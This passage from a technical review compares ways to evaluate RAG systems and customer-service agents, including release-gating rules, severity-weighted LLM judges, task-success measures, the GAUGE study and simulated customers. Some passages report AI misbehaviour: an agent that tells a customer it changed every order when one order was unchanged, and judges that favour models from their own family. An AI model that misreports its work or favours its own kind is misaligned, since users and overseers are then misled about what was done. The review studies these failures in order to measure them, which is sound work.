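Missing evidence never counts as a pass. An invalid score from the judge is not recorded as 0 either, because it would then look the same as the score for a very bad answer.

If the broadband firm lists P3 as the expected source, AGO blocks System A and sends System B to manual review because of its deposit promise. That is sensible for one question, but a single blocked question blocks the whole version. If the firm lists expected sources for all its test questions, one missed passage will stop the release. Few retrievers find every expected passage, so the firm would have to apply this rule only to questions where a miss does serious harm.

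To compare a new version with the old one, AGO also calculates the risk that the new one is worse by a margin that matters:

$$\rho = P(p_{\text{new}} < p_{\text{old}} - \delta)$$

AGO calculates $\rho$, the probability that the new version's true pass rate $p$ is more than $\delta$ below the old version's, where $\delta$ is 0.03 by default. The calculation first treats every pass rate as equally likely, then updates on the test results and combines groups of questions by weight. AGO blocks the new version if $\rho$ is at least 0.8 and sends it to people for review if $\rho$ is at least 0.5, or 0.4 in a stricter setting. For example, if all the questions are in one group and the old version passes 85 of 100 while the new one passes 80, $\rho$ is about 0.64 and the new version goes to review.

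Zeloni and colleagues tested this rule on simulated passes and failures, comparing the stricter setting with a simple rule that releases a version unless its observed pass rate falls by more than three points. These are the results with 100 questions.

| True change in pass rate | Simple rule releases | AGO releases |
|---|---|---|
| Five points worse | 38.4% | 29.9% |
| No change | 76.6% | 70.0% |
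| Five points better | 97.7% | 95.9% |

Even with 200 questions, AGO released 22.2 percent of the worse versions. At its default setting, it released worse versions about as often as the simple rule did. Zeloni and colleagues got these figures from random draws and give no results for real releases.

Before an LLM judge may block anything, AGO requires at least 100 answers from the client's own subject area, labelled by two people, with at least 30 percent of the labels in the smaller class. Zeloni and colleagues show why this is needed by testing judges on 1,200 answers from 12 public collections. GPT-4.1 nano scored a supported answer above an unsupported one only 60 percent of the time (guessing gives 50 percent), although its output was always well formed and its explanations were plausible. GPT-4o did so 78 percent of the time overall, but only 62 percent on legal contracts. On one collection,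 GPT-4o's verdicts at a pass mark of 0.8 were almost unrelated to the labels. The labels came from language models that the collection's creators had calibrated against people, so they contain errors too.

### Severity weights

Scores can be weighted to reflect that some faults matter more than others. Chhabra, Medrano and Verma (2026), in *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems*, used GPT-4 to score technical support answers at Dell on eight metrics in a single prompt. The prompt included the conversation, the customer's case, the retrieved passages and the answer.

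For each metric, the judge first identifies the worst fault, which limits the score. A severe fault allows at most 0.30, a moderate one 0.60 and a minor one 0.85. The final score is a weighted sum:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_i s_i$$

Grounding, which resembles faithfulness, has a weight of 0.20. Retrieval correctness and helpfulness have weights of 0.15 each, and the other five metrics have 0.10 each. Those five include whether the passages are sufficient and whether the answer's steps would resolve the case.

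The judge knows the customer's situation, so it might notice that none of System A's passages covers price rises. If it gives System A 0 for sufficiency, 0 for resolving the case and 1 for everything else, System A scores 0.80 in total. System B also scores 0.80 if the judge gives it 0 for grounding because of the deposit and 1 for everything else. The weighted sum can hide a severe fault, because an answer that doesn't resolve the case at all can still score 0.90.

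Chhabra and colleagues compared two generators on short and long support cases, and repeated the scoring with a second judge.

| Cases | Judge | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.3 70B | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | GPT-4 | 0.735 | 0.720 | 0.65 |
| Short | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.664 | 0.606 | 0.0005 |
| Long | GPT-4 | 0.810 | 0.714 | 0.001 |
| Long | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.714 | 0.659 | 0.002 |

Both judges preferred gpt-oss, but the difference on short cases was statistically significant for only one of them. Weighting the scores equally, or giving retrieval more weight, typically changed the totals by less than 3 percent.

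The choice of faithfulness metric mattered more. On the long cases, Llama scored higher on a Ragas-style metric (0.81 to 0.60), while gpt-oss scored higher on the paper's own grounding metric (0.76 to 0.71).

The eight scores also don't seem to be independent. Both generators used the same retrieval pipeline and conversation histories, so they should have received the same passages. Yet on long cases the judge gave the passages a sufficiency score of 0.74 for gpt-oss and 0.65 for Llama. The quality of the answer probably affected how the judge scored the passages.

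Two experts checked 60 answers, and the judge agreed with them on 84 to 91 percent of yes-or-no verdicts for three of the metrics. Chhabra and colleagues also cite a correlation of 0.82 between the total and the helpfulness score as evidence that the total is valid, but this evidence is weak because helpfulness is part of the total and the same judge scored both. They didn't check whether the customers' problems were resolved.

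### A judge that reads the scores

The firm could also give an LLM judge both answers and all their scores, and ask which system is better. The judge could then treat an invented refund as more serious than an invented greeting, which fixed weights can't do. If System A's context recall was 0, the judge could use that score to explain why a faithful answer was wrong.

*Can LLMs Be Trusted for Evaluating RAG Systems?* (2025), a survey, describes the nearest published method, RAGElo. A language model is given two answers to the same question, with their retrieved passages, and chooses the better one. RAGElo then converts many such choices into an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. No published study seems to have tested whether a judge chooses better when it is also given metric scores.

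Without a reference answer, the scores would make the broadband judge more confident in the wrong choice. System A's faithfulness score of 1.0 is based on passages the judge already has, so it adds no new evidence. Giving the judge the customer's circumstances and the firm's record of the right outcome would help much more.

### Task success first, metrics second

The firm can choose the system that gives the most customers the right outcome, and use the metrics only to find out why the other customers didn't get it. In the table at the start of this section, task success alone gives the right choice.

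von Däniken and colleagues show why the firm also has to separate wrong answers from refusals. They ran three generators with the same embedding search on questions that people had typed into Google. The last column of the table follows from the first two.

| Generator | Right answer | Declined | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 23.9% | 2.8% | 73.3% |
| Gemma3 12B | 24.2% | 25.6% | 50.2% |
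| Qwen3.5 9B | 24.3% | 35.5% | 40.2% |

The three generators are tied on task success, but Apertus gave far more wrong answers than Qwen. This matters because a broadband customer who gets a wrong answer may pay a fee, while one who gets no answer can phone the firm. As in the other results, an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference.

Their model can also show where to look for improvement. Let $r$ be the share of questions for which retrieval succeeds, $a$ the share of questions that the generator declines and $t$ the share of its attempted answers that are right, with + for successful retrieval and − for failed retrieval:

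$$\text{Task success} = r(1-a_+)\,t_+ + (1-r)(1-a_-)\,t_-$$

For Qwen, $r$ is 0.347, $a_+$ is 0.060, $t_+$ is 0.494, $a_-$ is 0.513 and $t_-$ is 0.256, which gives a task success of 0.24. If retrieval always succeeded and the generator stayed the same, task success would be 0.94 × 0.494 = 0.46. This is probably optimistic, because the questions on which retrieval fails may also be harder to answer. If the generator always answered correctly when it had the evidence and retrieval stayed the same, task success would be 0.43. Both the retriever and the generator therefore have plenty of room for improvement.

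Task success has its own blind spots. It ignores System B's deposit promise, and it rewards System A's lucky answer to the five-week customer.

### What GAUGE found

Many developers release whichever version of a system scores higher when an LLM judge rates its conversations with simulated users. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) compared this practice with a checkable measure of success. They built 25 agents from 14 models by six companies, running most of the models at two temperature settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer in about 3,700 conversations with these agents, using shop and airline tasks from τ²-bench. Like its predecessor, τ-bench, this benchmark measures success mainly by the final state of a database.

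Bodhwani and colleagues also collected opinions on a scale from 1 to 7:

- An LLM judge scored the service after reading the whole conversation, the customer's task and the agent's actions.
- Another prompt had the model rate how the conversation felt to a customer, using only the visible messages.
- Three people rated 150 conversations, also from the visible messages.

The judge that saw the task ranked the agents in almost the same order as the database check, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94 when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge. Across four judge models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the correlation ranged from 0.84 to 0.94. The ranking also changed little when GPT-5.4 played the customer, with a correlation of 0.93.

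Close comparisons were much less reliable. Opus 4.8 preferred the less successful agent in 27 (31 percent) of the 87 pairs whose success rates differed by less than ten points, compared with 0.9 percent of pairs that were further apart. None of the four judges ranked the 11 strongest agents significantly better than chance.

The judge may have been right in some of the 27 cases counted as errors. Most of the agents' success rates have a standard error of three to four points, so in a close pair the agent with the lower measured success may be the better one. The 31 percent is also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 12 to 50 percent.

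People's satisfaction was no guide to success at all.

| Rating | Failed, among conversations rated well | Failed, among all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| LLM rating how the conversation felt | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| LLM judge that saw the task and actions | 20.0% | 40.2% |

Conversations that the three people rated 5 or higher failed as often as the rest of their sample. The 57.5 percent failure rate comes from only 40 conversations, in a sample chosen to include many failures, so it doesn't mean that most satisfied customers in general get a bad result. The raters were also reading other people's conversations, but Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap among people who had held the conversations themselves.

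In one conversation, a customer asked to change all pending T-shirt orders to a purple shirt. The agent said it had made the changes, and the customer left satisfied, but one order had not changed. Both LLM ratings were 7 out of 7, and the average human rating was 5.5. The judge that was given the agent's actions also missed the error, although having them improved its verdicts on average.

Bodhwani and colleagues tested 12 versions of one agent, four of them deliberately weakened, with six simulated customer personas: cooperative, impatient, distracted, anxious, terse and a sceptical haggler. Average success on the shop tasks fell from 0.47 with the benchmark's ordinary customer to 0.27 with these personas, but the versions ranked in a similar order. Nobody compared the personas with real customers, so the lower figure isn't necessarily more realistic. Satisfaction depended strongly on the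 persona, and differed by 1.2 points out of 7 between the anxious and haggling customers even though they succeeded equally often.

Judges also favoured agents from their own family. Opus 4.8 scored agents higher than GPT-5.5 did overall, but the gap was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for others. This comparison can't show whether Opus scored Claude agents too high or GPT-5.5 scored them too low. Opus still ranked three OpenAI agents above all others, although a Claude agent had the highest success rate. Self-preference therefore matters most when a firm uses a fixed pass mark, since 0.75 points can decide whether a system passes.

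Bodhwani and colleagues tried several cheap remedies:

- Averaging the four judges gave 27 wrong choices out of 87, the same as the best single judge.
- Reweighting the personas to match human ratings helped on the data used to set the weights, but not on customer types left out of it.
- Checking whether each conversation had ended normally caught the crippled agents for free. In the main test, though, 96.5 percent of the failed conversations had ended normally.
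- Declining to choose when the judge's scores were too close cut the error rate to 14.8 percent. The judge then ranked only 31 to 49 percent of the close pairs.

When two systems were close, the only remedy that worked was declining to choose between them based on the scores. This suits a firm that can treat the systems as tied and decide by cost or by testing them with people.

### A checkable success measure for RAG

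These were customer-service agents, which change bookings and orders in a database that a program can inspect. A RAG system that answers questions makes no such changes, because its result is what the customer believes afterwards. If the customer fills in a short form instead of writing a closing line, that belief is easy to check against the firm's hidden record.

| | Letter ten days ago | Letter five weeks ago | Flatmate wants the contract |
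|---|---|---|---|
| Is it possible now? | Yes | Yes | The pages don't cover this |
| Cost | 0 euros | 105 euros | Unknown |
| Days left at this price | 20 | No limit | Unknown |
| Passages needed | P3 | P2 and P3 | None |

When the conversation ends, the simulated customer fills in the first three rows from what it has learned, or writes "don't know". A program compares the form with the record and marks the outcome as right, unresolved or wrong. For the flatmate, "don't know" is the right outcome. The firm can calculate context recall using the record's last row, without further marking.

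A separate check should flag any statement about money or deadlines that the firm's pages don't support. System B would get the outcome right but still receive a flag for its statement about the deposit.

The simulated customer may misread the answer or fill in a cost on the form from its general knowledge. To check for this, a second model made by a different company could fill in the same form using only the conversation, and a person could read the cases where the two forms differ.

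A model can draft the records from the documents, but people need to check them. In *MH-RAG-DIVE*, two reviewers found that 93 percent of the sampled questions had a correct standalone version and reference answer. With 200 goals, a similar error rate would leave about 14 faulty records, enough to hide a small difference between two systems. No published study seems to have scored a RAG system by what simulated customers believe at the end.

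### One model in several roles

Suppose one model writes the answers, simulates the customer and judges the conversation. If it counts the 30 days from when the new price takes effect instead of from the date of the notice, it gives the customer a wrong deadline. Because the simulated customer and the judge share this mistake, the customer accepts the deadline and the judge marks no error.

If the generator and the judge each misread one rule in ten independently, the judge misses one error per hundred answers, but it misses ten if both misread the same rules. Bal and Puhan used GPT-4o mini to both write and judge the answers, which they name as a limitation of their study.

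Using models from different companies as judges reduces self-preference, but it may not remove shared mistakes. If three judges each independently chose wrongly on 31 percent of close pairs, a majority vote would be wrong on about 23 percent. Averaging four judges from two companies brought no improvement, and Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that the judges get the same pairs wrong. Their own data make this less clear, since all five scoring methods were wrong on only four of the 60 close pairs that at least one of them got wrong.

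The choice of simulated customer affects the success rate more than the ranking. The 12 versions had an average success rate of 0.32 on matching shop tasks with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer and 0.21 with GPT-5.4. The best protection against shared errors is a record of the right outcome that a person has checked against the firm's pages.

### Tests with real users on the same systems

No published study seems to have tested the same RAG systems with RAG metrics, simulated users and real users. The closest is by Zerhoudi and colleagues, who compared simulated messages with ones that TREC's organisers wrote, and scored only retrieval.

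On the harder of two sets of conversations, the retriever's average nDCG@5 was 0.016 with human messages and about 0.15 with messages from a prompted simulator. A firm that required a score of at least 0.05 and tested only with the simulator would have approved a retriever that failed real users. The retriever found no relevant passage for 86 percent of the human messages, but in 57 percent of those cases it found one for the simulated version. Asking the simulator to be brief reduced the overestimate from 0.136 to 0.087, and training it on real messages reduced it to 0.014. On the easier set, the simulator showed no clear bias.

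*MH-RAG-DIVE* compares simulated conversations with single human-written questions from a fixed collection. Its two simulators disagreed about which of two small embedding models was worse. On a working RAG system for municipal software, correctness was 0.88 on the company's own questions, 0.84 with the older simulator and 0.65 with the newer one. The company had tuned its system on its own questions, which probably raised the first score. Without results from real users, nobody can tell which score is closest to the truth, and the researchers recommend adding feedback from real users.

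Two studies of other kinds of AI system have compared offline scores with the behaviour of live users. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports on 20 versions of a coding model, each tested against a control version in a live experiment. None of the correlations it shows between benchmark scores and user behaviour was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With so few versions, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

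*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), by contrast, found a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions of a chatbot between an offline score that predicts "Love" reactions and the change in those reactions among live users. The researchers had trained the scoring model on such user signals, which makes the prediction easier. Given GAUGE's results, a firm also shouldn't assume that users love correct answers more than pleasant ones.

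### A procedure for the broadband firm

The steps below combine the parts with the best evidence. Nobody has tested the whole procedure.

| Step | What the firm does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decides how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and which faults block a release | Proposed. AGO uses blocking rules, but no published results show better releases |
| 2 | Writes about 200 goals with hidden records, including some that no page covers | Partly tested. Models can draft questions and answers; the belief form is untested |
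| 3 | Uses different companies' models as customer, judge and generator, and compares simulated messages with its chat logs | Partly tested. Self-preference measured on agents, the effect of simulated messages on search |
| 4 | Checks the judge on at least 100 labelled answers from its own systems, then corrects the judge's averages with prediction-powered inference | Tested on RAG answers, where judges varied greatly between subjects |
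| 5 | Runs both systems on the same goals with the same simulated customers and several personas | Tested on agents; tested on RAG only with cooperative customers |
| 6 | Removes any system with a blocking fault | Proposed, as in step 1 |
| 7 | Compares the shares of right, unresolved and wrong outcomes, and calls a small difference a tie | Tested on agents with judge scores; untested with RAG outcomes |
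| 8 | Uses recall, faithfulness and the whole, listed and split forms of a question to find the cause of failures | Tested on RAG |
| 9 | Settles a tie with a few dozen people or a trial on a small share of customers | Untested as a check on RAG metrics |
| 10 | Repeats steps 3 to 5 when the judge or simulator model changes | Proposed in both AGO and GAUGE |

In step 7, the largest difference that counts as a tie depends on how often the two systems get different results on the same goal. If $d$ is the share of goals on which only one system succeeds and $n$ is the number of goals, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference in task success is roughly $1.96\sqrt{d/n}$. With 200 goals and different results on 40 of them, the margin is about six points. If System B leads by ten points, the firm can choose it once the deposit promise is fixed. If it leads by three, the firm should treat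 the systems as tied and go on to step 9.
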